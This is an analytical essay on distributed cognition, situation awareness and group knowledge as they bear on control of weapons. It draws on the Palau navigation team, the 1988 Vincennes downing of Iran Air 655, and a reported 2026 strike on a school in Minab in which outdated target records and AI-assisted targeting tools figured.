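*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the Palau's propulsion plant lost steam while the ship was entering San Diego harbor. The breakdown also disabled the gyrocompass. *Gyrocompass Error*, a Navy training text, warns that one power failure can make the whole gyrocompass system useless, and that the crew must then use the magnetic compass, which needs no electricity. A large ship keeps moving for a long way without its engines, so the team still needed position fixes, probably more than before.

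Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker can measure a landmark's direction only from the ship's bow. Somebody then has to turn this relative bearing into a true one:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading is the ship's direction according to the magnetic compass. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own iron, and it changes with the heading. *Compasses*, another chapter of the navigation manual, explains that variation, the angle between true north and magnetic north, depends on the ship's location. Navigators add easterly corrections and subtract westerly ones. In an invented example, a relative bearing of 80 degrees, a compass heading of 335, a deviation of 2 and a variation of 14 add up to 431. Subtracting a full circle of 360 degrees leaves a true bearing of 71 degrees.

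The arithmetic is easy, but a fix needs three bearings and therefore nine additions, while the ship is drifting and people are shouting numbers. Leaving out the 2-degree deviation would move the line for a landmark two nautical miles away by about 130 meters. As long as the ship holds its heading, the last three terms are the same for every landmark, so the team can add them once and reuse the total. This reduces the nine additions to five and suggests a way to split the sum between two people.

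The team had no procedure for dividing up this extra work. Hutchins describes a rather chaotic search through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out, after which the team settled into a stable arrangement. Looking back, he thought it was just the kind of solution one would hope a designer could produce, though nobody had designed it. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of mental labor came mostly from each person adjusting to the demands that reached them. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

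This shows that a team can be more adaptable than its written procedures. It is less encouraging for weapons, because the navigators had help that the people in the radar attack lack. They knew that something was wrong. *Gyrocompass Error* says that all naval ships have alarms for a loss of power to the gyrocompass. No alarm sounds when dust makes a classifier unreliable. The navigators also got many tries, and could see from each set of lines whether the last attempt had worked. A team that has to learn by trial and error during a single engagement will probably learn too late.

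### When more communication makes a group worse

Using a computer simulation, Hutchins found that when knowledge is divided among people, more communication is, surprisingly, not always better.

Each simulated person was a small connectionist network whose linked units stood for hypotheses about a situation. Compatible hypotheses strengthened each other and conflicting ones weakened each other, so each network eventually settled on one coherent interpretation. The networks could start with different leanings and receive different evidence. Hutchins varied which networks communicated with each other, how strongly, and when. If the networks influenced each other heavily from the start, the group quickly settled on the interpretation closest to its initial leanings, and evidence against it then had little effect. If they first worked alone for a while, they kept more of their differences, and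 the evidence was more likely to affect the result.

A much cruder example shows why timing matters. Five people look at a blurred picture of a vehicle. Each leans slightly toward "radar vehicle" (+1), and each will receive evidence for "truck" (−3). If they all take in the evidence first, each ends at −2 and correctly concludes that it is a truck. If they talk first, and each adds the other four leanings to their own, everyone rises to +5. The same evidence then brings them down only to +2, so all five still conclude that it is a radar vehicle. They are also more confident than they were at the start, although talking added no information about the vehicle.

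In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a largely hostile review of the book, Shalizi says that these simulations do nothing to support its argument. They are not evidence of how real crews behave, because the result depends on how strongly the programmer lets the networks influence each other. But they do show that a group can go wrong in this way even if nobody in it is careless or dishonest. Some evidence from real people also suggests that seeing more of what others do can hurt a group's performance. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig describes an experiment in which each member of a network had to choose a different color from their neighbors. Groups finished faster when members could see only their immediate neighbors than when they could see more of the network.

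In the radar attack, the engineer should therefore tell the operator early how the weapon can fail, including that a tall load looks like an antenna in dust. But it may be better for the operator to look at the road before hearing how sure the analyst is that a radar vehicle is there, because someone who expects an antenna is more likely to see one.

### What the bridge has that the radar attack lacks

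Hutchins's navigation team checks its work against the world every few minutes, its members can hear each other and have overlapping skills, and the job changes slowly. These conditions explain much of why divided work on the bridge is reliable, and they are mostly absent from the radar attack.

On the bridge, a bad fix usually lasts about three minutes, because the team takes the next one from new bearings on the coastline. The latest image behind the analyst's fact (F1) is nine days old. The unit's check that the target is still there and the operator's watch on the road (F5) partly make up for this. But no person or instrument checks the classifier's label before the dive, and a later correction cannot save a truck driver who has been killed.

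A weapon could have a check similar to the navigator's third line. For example, engineers could add a radar receiver to the munition and allow a dive only if the camera identifies a radar vehicle and the receiver detects radar signals from it. A loaded truck may look like a radar vehicle in dust, but it emits no radar signals. The receiver would fail for different reasons than the camera, and its failures would usually be safer. If the enemy crew switched off the radar, the munition would not attack the radar vehicle, but it would not attack the trucks either.

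The people involved in the radar attack can hardly overhear one another, because the tester's report (F3) was finished before the operator went near the road and the engineer (F4) is on another continent. Sharing a room would help, but it would not rule out mistakes. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes were working close together in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. It matters more that whoever hears a fact can recognize its importance. A plotter can recognize an odd bearing because he has worked as a bearing taker, but an operator who heard the engineer mention blurred outlines might not realize this was a warning about trucks.

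The missing overlap in skills is probably the most serious difference. In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, the operator has access to the dangerous situation but lacks the knowledge to recognize it, and the engineer who could recognize it has no access. On the bridge, the career path gives one person both. Armed forces are unlikely to make every operator spend years building classifiers first, but they could get some of the benefit by sending operators to watch trials. Pictures would help too. One finding Shalizi takes from Hutchins is that a verbal description can be very unhelpful to someone who does not know what the thing looks like. A dozen pictures of trucks the classifier misidentified may teach an operator more than a sentence about dust.

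The commander (F6) also risks reading a number without understanding it if the tester's figure comes without the test conditions. The bearing takers on the Palau, by contrast, knew what their numbers were for.

Finally, the navigators' methods have had a long time to mature. Bazerman traces the activity back over "tens of centuries". Landmarks also stay where they are, so a sailor's experience remains useful for years. The tester's error rate applies to one version of a classifier, and the next software update may change it without anyone on the road noticing. Nobody on shore was trying to mislead the Palau either, whereas an enemy can alter or disguise its vehicles.

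So Hutchins gives good reason to think that divided work can be reliable, but not that the division itself makes it reliable. His evidence is also fairly narrow. Shalizi points out that it concerns one task on a couple of ships in a single navy, whose procedures had been redesigned over several centuries. The radar attack resembles the bridge in having specialists, instruments and a chain of command, but these are not the features that catch errors on the bridge.

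### Cognition without a group mind

Even where a team is reliable, it is not obvious that anything beyond its members is thinking, and reviewers of Hutchins's book disagreed about this. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, took it to show that cognition has "nothing to do with minds nor with individuals". Shalizi disagreed. He saw the chart as an external aid for the quartermaster of the watch, not something inside the mind of a ship, and he found no representation in the book that could not be assigned to a single person.

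Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, takes a position between these two. He accepts that people, instruments and charts can form one cognitive system, and extends the idea to laboratories. He says that asking who is gathering the data at a particle accelerator in Indiana is a badly framed question, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather it together. But he sees no need to give this system a mind. He would rather say impersonally that scientists have established a result than invent a collective being that knows it. In a later paper on the Hubble Space Telescope, *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (Giere, 2003), he adds that the agency in such a system is still ordinary human agency.

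Giere also has to say where the system ends. The accelerator runs on electricity from coal mined in Montana, but he excludes the mine because it only makes it possible to get any data at all. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be part of the system, because it would affect what the results were. By this test, the system behind the radar attack includes the engineer and the tester, although they finished their work long before the attack, but not the people who supply the operator's electricity. Giere is inclined to go further and include anything that affects the quality of the output, designed or not. That would seem to include the dust, which is a strange result, though he does not think such borderline cases are worth arguing over.

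Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that this is still individual cognition with a different name. Giere's reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, defends keeping people at the center while letting the cognitive process extend beyond them. Keeping people at the center seems an advantage for human control of weapons, because if agency stays with them, a commander cannot excuse a bad launch by saying that the system decided.

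Giere's view gives some support to weakening the first premise, that controlling the attack requires knowledge of all six facts. He says that how well a cognitive system does its job is largely an empirical matter. So one could test the whole arrangement of analyst, munition, operator and commander, and accept it if it reliably hits radar vehicles and spares trucks, even if no member knows all six facts. But the impersonal phrase "it has been established" does not remove the need for testing. Nobody has established how reliable the classifier is in dust, so the phrase would be false if applied to it.

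Ludwig is more skeptical. He defines distributed cognition as several people intentionally solving a problem together, each drawing on their own knowledge and skills. He agrees that this happens all the time but denies that the usual examples show a group that thinks in its own right. He is criticizing a 2010 paper in which Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argued that groups have cognitive abilities of their own because they can solve problems that no member could solve alone.

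Much of his case rests on the meaning of sentences such as "we lifted the piano". If each person lifted it separately, each was the agent of their own lifting. If they lifted it together, there was one lifting, and every member was an agent of it. In logical notation, the two readings differ only in the order of "for every member" and "there is an event", and neither includes the group as an extra agent. "We fixed the ship's position" works the same way, so its truth does not show that the team has a mind.

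Theiner, Allen and Goldstone also appeal to a parity principle, under which a group performs a cognitive process if it carries out a process that would count as cognitive in someone's head. Ludwig answers with a dilemma. A lone navigator and a team of ten both turn three sightings into a position. If the same input and output are enough to make this the same process, the principle is false, because whether a process is thinking depends on how it turns the input into the output. If the steps in between must match too, one has to know already that the group's steps amount to thinking before applying the principle, so the principle can't help establish that they do.

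Ludwig argues that the individuals and the way they interact already explain the result, so he sees nothing left for a group mind to explain. In a team that assembles a radio, for example, no member may know all the steps, but each knows some of them and knows when to call on the others. He does not claim that a group mind is impossible.

Ludwig also requires real problem solving to be intentional. People who cut across a campus lawn gradually wear down a network of paths, which under the right conditions comes close to the shortest possible network. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone describe the walkers as solving a hard mathematical problem. On Ludwig's view they don't solve it, because none of them is trying to. This requirement casts doubt on Hutchins's claim that the organization on the Palau discovered its new division of labor. The sailors were trying together to find the ship's position.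 But insofar as nobody was looking for the new arrangement, Ludwig would presumably say that the team got better at the job without having learned how.

This limits how far anyone can weaken the first premise. Suppose the munition spares every truck for a year only because the wind happens to be calm at every launch. The attacks turn out as the commander wanted, but on Ludwig's principle nobody has solved the problem of telling trucks from radar vehicles in dust, because nobody has tried to. Reliability counts toward control only if somebody aims at it. On his account, several people can share this work, and none of them has to know all six facts. But at least one of them has to ask whether the classifier works in dust, and in the radar attack nobody has asked.

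## What a combat team is aware of as a whole

Whether anyone asks about the dust depends partly on what people notice during the attack and how they interpret it. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, call this *situation awareness*. They agree that an operator can have a lot of it or a little, but disagree about whether a team or a ship can have it too. If a whole ship can be aware of something, a correct reading on one of its screens might count as knowledge behind the captain's decision. The USS Vincennes is a hard case for this idea because its crew's consoles correctly showed that the airliner they shot down was climbing.

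### In the members' heads or in the whole system

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published a model in 1995 that divides situation awareness into three stages: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The operator in the radar attack might see a tall blurred shape, realize that it is a loaded truck, and foresee that the munition will reach it within a minute. All three stages happen in one person's head. Endsley considers a team aware enough when each member has the awareness required for their own job, and when members who need the same fact all have it right. The commander and the operator both need to know about the dust, but the analyst does not.

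*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) instead attributes awareness to the whole system of people and devices, and describes it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In one example, a firefighter carries a gas detector into a building. The detector shows that the gas is above a threshold, the firefighter reads the display and pauses in the doorway, and the incident commander sees the pause and orders the crew back. Nobody describes the full situation to anyone else, and the commander doesn't need to know the reading. On this account, even the detector has some awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information.

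The members' pictures of the situation therefore have to be compatible, but they need not be the same. Stanton and colleagues think making people share more can do harm, since each extra message takes time and may draw attention to the wrong thing. This fits Hutchins's simulation, in which early communication made groups worse at using evidence. Stanton and colleagues would rather have each member know who is likely to know what. Salmon, one of those colleagues, later developed the idea of compatible awareness in a thesis and added "transactive" awareness, which people and devices build up by exchanging information.

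The two sides differ less in practice than in name. Endsley doesn't require team members to have identical pictures of the situation, and Stanton and colleagues allow that individuals have their own awareness. But they disagree about whether a device can be aware of anything, and this affects what each side measures.

### Freezing the exercise and mapping the concepts

In Endsley's method, researchers stop a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the participants about the situation. The researchers then compare the answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment.

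Suppose they do this in a rehearsal of the radar attack and ask the commander and the operator ten questions that both jobs depend on, such as whether dust is blowing and how old the latest image is. The operator gets eight right, the commander gets seven right, and they are both right on six, which leaves one question that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, they agree on seven questions, but only six of those shared answers are correct. A team can therefore agree on a lot without being well informed, and the test can detect this because it scores answers against the truth.

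The method interrupts the work, relies on short-term memory, and can't be used during a real attack, because nobody can freeze one. It also covers only what the researchers thought to ask. If they had never heard from the engineer, they would probably not ask what dust does to the classifier.

Stanton and colleagues map concepts instead. They studied a simulated operations room of a British Type 23 frigate in exercises with air, surface and submarine threats. An observer sat behind one of the officers, plugged into the officer's console and recorded radio exchanges, gestures and written notes. The researchers also interviewed an expert about each decision, asking, for example, what information was available at the time. They extracted "knowledge objects" from the answers, which are things that people detect, classify or handle, and linked them with simple relations such as "has" (a platform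 has weapons) and "causes".

The resulting network had 64 knowledge objects. Twelve of them, including threat, range, radar and intent, had at least five links to others, and the researchers treated these as the core. They then marked which core objects each phase used. Identifying targets used 5 of the 12 and engaging them used 10. The researchers hypothesize that this may mean the workload rises as the shot approaches. Intelligence was a core object only in the planning phase. If real operations work like this, the team could easily have lost track of an old intelligence record (F2) by the time somebody fires.

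Other researchers have used similar networks. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008) followed an aircrew through simulated air battles and found that how awareness was distributed among the crew changed with the phase of the battle. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* examined three scenarios on a British electricity network and found that the people and devices involved held "disparate but complementary" awareness.

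These maps show who needs a piece of information and when, but not whether anyone has it right. The frigate network is an ideal, built afterward from what an expert said the work requires. "Altitude" could be just as active in a crew that gets the altitude backward as in one that reads it correctly.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes had Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles against them. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, two of the ship's missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board. The main source on what happened is the Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances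 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

The first mistake was about the type of aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar signal with a code. The identification supervisor aimed a code reader at the airport when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reader picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to the room, and another sailor added the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screen. The ship's automatic system had recorded only the airliner's real code, which was in a mode that civilian aircraft use.

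According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. In radio warnings to the aircraft, the ship's crew gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. But in the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. Several others later remembered low altitudes too.

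| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's system (feet) | Altitude that a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| About 12, near the decision to fire | 12,000 | 7,800 |

The comparison resembles Endsley's test, but the questions came days later, which is a serious weakness. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the moment when the wreck was falling through that altitude, half a minute after the missiles hit. Still, the table suggests one way the mistake could have arisen. Anyone who believed at the time that the aircraft had already reached 12,000 feet would have taken a correct reading of 10,000 feet as a sign that it was descending.

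The captain, William Rogers, learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before deciding to fire. He was watching the gunboats, and the large screens could not show live altitudes. For the air picture, he relied on an experienced officer in the next seat, who passed on the coordinator's reports without checking them. The officer later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The correct altitude was available on a small display in front of that officer.

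So Rogers heard that an F-14 was ignoring warnings, had left the usual route, and was descending toward the ship and speeding up. The aircraft was in fact ignoring the warnings and gradually gaining speed. But it was inside its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide. The screen showed the corridor as a single line, and the aircraft was a few miles to one side of that line. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Rogers held fire until the aircraft was 11 miles away, although the admiral in command had already agreed that he could engage it at 20. The admiral had no usable live data link, so he relied on the ship's reports when he agreed.

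The false picture persisted after the attack. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its corridor. The inquiry contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The reused track number

One explanation for the reported descent is that somebody looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis labels each aircraft with a track number, and the Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labeled it 4131. When the ships' computers matched the two reports, the Vincennes switched to 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship assigned 4474, which was now free, to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away.

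In *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's chief historian writes that Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) compared the crew's memories with the system data and found support for Rogers's explanation, which included the track number and a second aircraft. It therefore gave stress less weight than the inquiry had.

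Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover problem" occurred, since no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at the same time. But someone could still have asked about 4474 after that number was reassigned, and his own timeline records the reassignment.

The recorded speeds give the track-number explanation some support. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but the ship's report after the attack gave its speed as 445. About two minutes before the shot, one crew member had called up the aircraft that now had the number 4474 for five seconds, and that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The timing fits less well, because the Vincennes's system dropped the other aircraft about 40 seconds later, apparently before the coordinator began reporting a descent. The coordinator also remembered that the airliner's number had changed, and Fogarty's timeline doesn't include the question that Cox describes.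 A mix-up could explain why some of the crew thought the airliner was descending when it was still 20 miles away, but it is a less convincing explanation for the last reports.

Fogarty suggests an explanation for the reports of a descent: the coordinator either confused altitude with range or called out only the range, which listeners then took for altitude. This is quite plausible, because an aircraft 11, 10 and then 9 miles away would sound like one at 11,000, 10,000 and then 9,000 feet. The Navy's medical experts proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently.

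The sources don't establish which explanation is right, but under each explanation, the correct altitude was in the ship's computers and on several consoles when Rogers turned the firing key.

### Correct information that did not guide the decision

In the radar attack, the facts about dust and trucks are never combined. On the Vincennes, a single console showed both the climb and the civilian code, but the crew still attacked. The knowledge condition therefore requires that the right facts be gathered in one place and that they affect the decision.

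It is less certain that a correct altitude alone would have changed this decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data system had been his only source. Rogers would then have had the correct label as well as the correct altitude, so Fogarty's judgment is compatible with Crowe's. If Crowe is right, the more important failure was that nobody withdrew the label "F-14".

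Someone who agrees with Endsley would attribute the failure to particular people. The coordinator misperceived or misreported the altitude, the officer beside Rogers misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, and Rogers therefore projected an attack that was not coming. All three shared the same mistaken picture of a diving fighter.

Stanton and colleagues argue that the links between people and devices matter more than the individual members. Several of these links failed on the Vincennes: the code reader did not follow the aircraft, the track number changed, and the altitude could reach Rogers only by word of mouth. Their point about knowing who knows what also applies to the Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but Cox reports that he assumed the Vincennes had better information and did not pass his judgment on.

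The system view seems to imply that the Vincennes as a whole was aware that the aircraft was climbing, because if a gas detector can hold awareness, so can the console that showed the aircraft's altitude. Defenders of the view can reply that their definition requires *activated* knowledge, and that the altitude on the console was not active in the decision whether to fire. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that a record in the system is not enough for awareness. They also need a test of when knowledge is active in a decision, which a map of concepts doesn't supply.

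Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition suggests testing whether the decision would have been different if the recorded fact had been different. Rogers heard that a climbing aircraft was descending, and would presumably have heard the same about one that really was descending. His belief about the altitude therefore did not depend on the actual altitude, so the ship's altitude data, however accurate, did not help satisfy the knowledge condition.

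The two views lead to different repairs, and the Navy planned some of each. Fogarty recommended looking into a way to show altitude on the large screens and to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft. The defense secretary announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The display changes seem more likely to work, because they don't depend on anyone staying calm. In the radar attack, the equivalent would be to put the engineer's warning about dust on the operator's launch screen whenever dust is blowing. A warning on page 40 of the target folder would be just as accurate, but the operator could launch without seeing it.

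## Knowledge that exists but is never put together

On the Vincennes, the airliner's correct altitude was on a display in front of the officer the captain relied on. In a planned attack, the facts that could prevent a mistake are often much more scattered, across different agencies and years-old records. Logicians use the term *distributed knowledge* for what follows from such facts taken together. The idea helps explain what went wrong before a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, and why control may require more than the right facts existing somewhere.

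### Four kinds of knowledge in a group

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, describes what people know by the situations they cannot rule out. Before looking at the road, the operator in the radar attack can rule out neither dust nor clear air. After looking, the operator can rule out clear air and so knows there is dust.

Let R<sub>i</sub> be the set of situations that person *i* cannot rule out. The real situation is always in this set, because nobody can know something false. Person *i* knows a statement *p*, written K<sub>i</sub> *p*, if *p* is true in every situation in R<sub>i</sub>. For a group of *n* people, this gives four notions:

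- **Someone knows** *p* if at least one member does: S *p* = K<sub>1</sub> *p* or K<sub>2</sub> *p* or … or K<sub>n</sub> *p*.
- **Everyone knows** *p* if each member does: E *p* = K<sub>1</sub> *p* and K<sub>2</sub> *p* and … and K<sub>n</sub> *p*.
- *p* is **common knowledge** if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end: C *p* = E *p* and EE *p* and EEE *p* and …
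- *p* is **distributed knowledge**, D *p*, if it is true in every situation that all the members together leave open, which is the intersection R<sub>1</sub> ∩ R<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ R<sub>n</sub>.

Common knowledge is the strongest of these forms of group knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, then everyone in the group knows it, which implies that someone knows it, which implies that the group has distributed knowledge of it. Distributed knowledge is the easiest to have, because the fact only needs to hold in the situations that no member can rule out.

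### Two buildings and one set of coordinates

Suppose a compound contains two buildings, A and B. One is a school and the other is a barracks, and a planner has coordinates for a strike on one of them. An analyst knows that A is the school but has never seen the coordinates. The planner knows that the coordinates are for A but does not know which building is the school. Either building could be the school and either could be the target, so there are four possible situations. The real one is situation 1, in which A is both the school and the target.

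| Situation | The school is | The coordinates denote | Do they denote the school? | For the analyst | For the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes | Open | Open |
| 2 | A | B | No | Open | Ruled out |
| 3 | B | A | No | Ruled out | Open |
| 4 | B | B | Yes | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The analyst cannot rule out situation 1 or situation 2. The coordinates denote the school in situation 1 but not in situation 2, so the analyst does not know whether the strike will hit the school. The planner is in the same position with situations 1 and 3. Only situation 1 is consistent with what both people know ({1, 2} ∩ {1, 3} = {1}), so they have distributed knowledge that the strike will hit the school, although neither of them knows it.

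The table also shows how everyone can know something that is not common knowledge. Both people can rule out situation 4, but the planner does not know that the analyst can. As far as the planner knows, B might be the school. If it were, the analyst would know that and could not rule out situation 4.

One sentence from the analyst, telling the planner that A is the school, would be enough to prevent the strike. The planner could then rule out situation 3 and would know what the coordinates denote. The analyst still would not know what they denote, but that does not matter as long as the planner acts. Preventing the strike also does not require common knowledge, which people cannot reach over an unreliable channel because they can never be sure that the last confirmation arrived.

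Under the definition of distributed knowledge, a group can include anyone, and its members need not have met or even heard of each other. A parent who takes a child to building A every morning and the planner have distributed knowledge that the coordinates denote the school, even if no analyst has ever looked at the building. By this standard, planners and neighbors have distributed knowledge of nearly every mistake of this kind. Saying that the truth "was known" therefore means little unless one also says by whom, and whether those people could have reached the planner in time.

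In the radar attack, the engineer and the operator have distributed knowledge that the classifier may mistake a truck for a radar vehicle today. They have no distributed knowledge of its error rate in dust because nobody has measured it.

### When talking is not enough

It may seem that people can always turn distributed knowledge into ordinary knowledge by talking for long enough, but this is not so.

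Suppose the analyst and the planner have no shared names for the buildings. The analyst's software files the school under one number, the planner's files the target under another, and neither person can describe a building well enough for the other to recognize it. The analyst can still say, "I know which building is the school, but not whether your coordinates denote it." That is true in all four situations, so the planner cannot use it to rule any out. The planner can only say something equally uninformative. The intersection still contains only situation 1, so they still have distributed knowledge, but they need a shared map to use it. The two track numbers for one airliner may have caused similar trouble on the Vincennes.

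People can also fail to combine what they know because they share their estimates without the evidence behind them. If the four situations are equally likely at the start, the analyst and the planner are each left with two, and each puts the chance that the coordinates denote the school at 50 percent. If they exchange only these estimates, they agree but learn nothing, because each would have given the same estimate in any of the four situations. Yet their combined evidence makes it certain that the coordinates denote the school. A form on which each office records how confident it is, but not why, could have the same effect.

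The definitions deal only with knowledge, so they leave out another obstacle, false belief. Suppose the planner wrongly believes that A is the barracks and B is the school. The planner's beliefs then allow only situation 3, which the analyst has ruled out. No situation fits both sets of beliefs, so pooling them produces a contradiction. Someone has to find out which of them is wrong, probably by looking at the building again. This version is the closest to what seems to have happened in Minab.

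### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. A missile hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. The school had already begun calling parents to collect their children because of bombing elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but an Iranian outlet cited in an Airwars record put it at 11:20.

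Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Associated Press reported that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168.

The change from base to school had been visible from above for years. The New York Times (2026) found that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to a CNN report cited in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete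 targets* (2026).

US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, drew up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times. The data still labeled the school building as a military target, so the planners had false information from an official source in addition to lacking the fact that the building was a school.

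In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool was not linked to the target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed the targets did not know about it.

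Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation as of late September 2026. President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, came closer to accepting responsibility when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Officials described the outdated record to several news organizations, and their accounts agree well. The account of the bypassed warnings is less well supported because it depends on three people who spoke to CNN.

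### MIDB, MARS and the Maven Smart System

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS. The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

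袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that both systems did at least indicate that the Iranian records needed updating before use. With thousands of targets to update, analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that threatened US forces most directly. They left fixed sites for later and had not reached the base in Minab when the war began.

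Accounts differ on how old the information was. CNN's sources described records more than ten years old, while The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If the second figure is right, the age of the image cannot be the whole explanation, because an image from 2019 should already have shown the fence. Someone would still have needed to check the image for signs of civilian use and then change the record.

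The usual safeguards may not have prompted anyone to do so. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally look over such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers who see only a current picture and a record that calls the place a base have little reason to find anything odd. Target vetting might have caught the mistake, but it is optional. According to The Decoder, one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it.

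The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, draws on these databases. The military uses it to generate targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage. To generate targets, it compares open sources with classified data such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, according to Defense One (2026). It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarize documents. Together, Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, The Decoder reports, and the military hit more than 3,000 in the first days.

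### Human error or reliance on AI

Reports disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times in March that this was unlikely and blamed a common kind of human error. Albergotti's sources said that people had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search might have revealed the school, which was included even in Iranian business listings.

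Later reports give AI a larger role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg in September that it had found a chain of failures, including "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems", outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines.

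These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the source of the mistake is a separate question from why nobody caught it. The false label came from the database, and there is no good evidence that AI put it there. AI may still have made the label harder to catch by speeding up the process around it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

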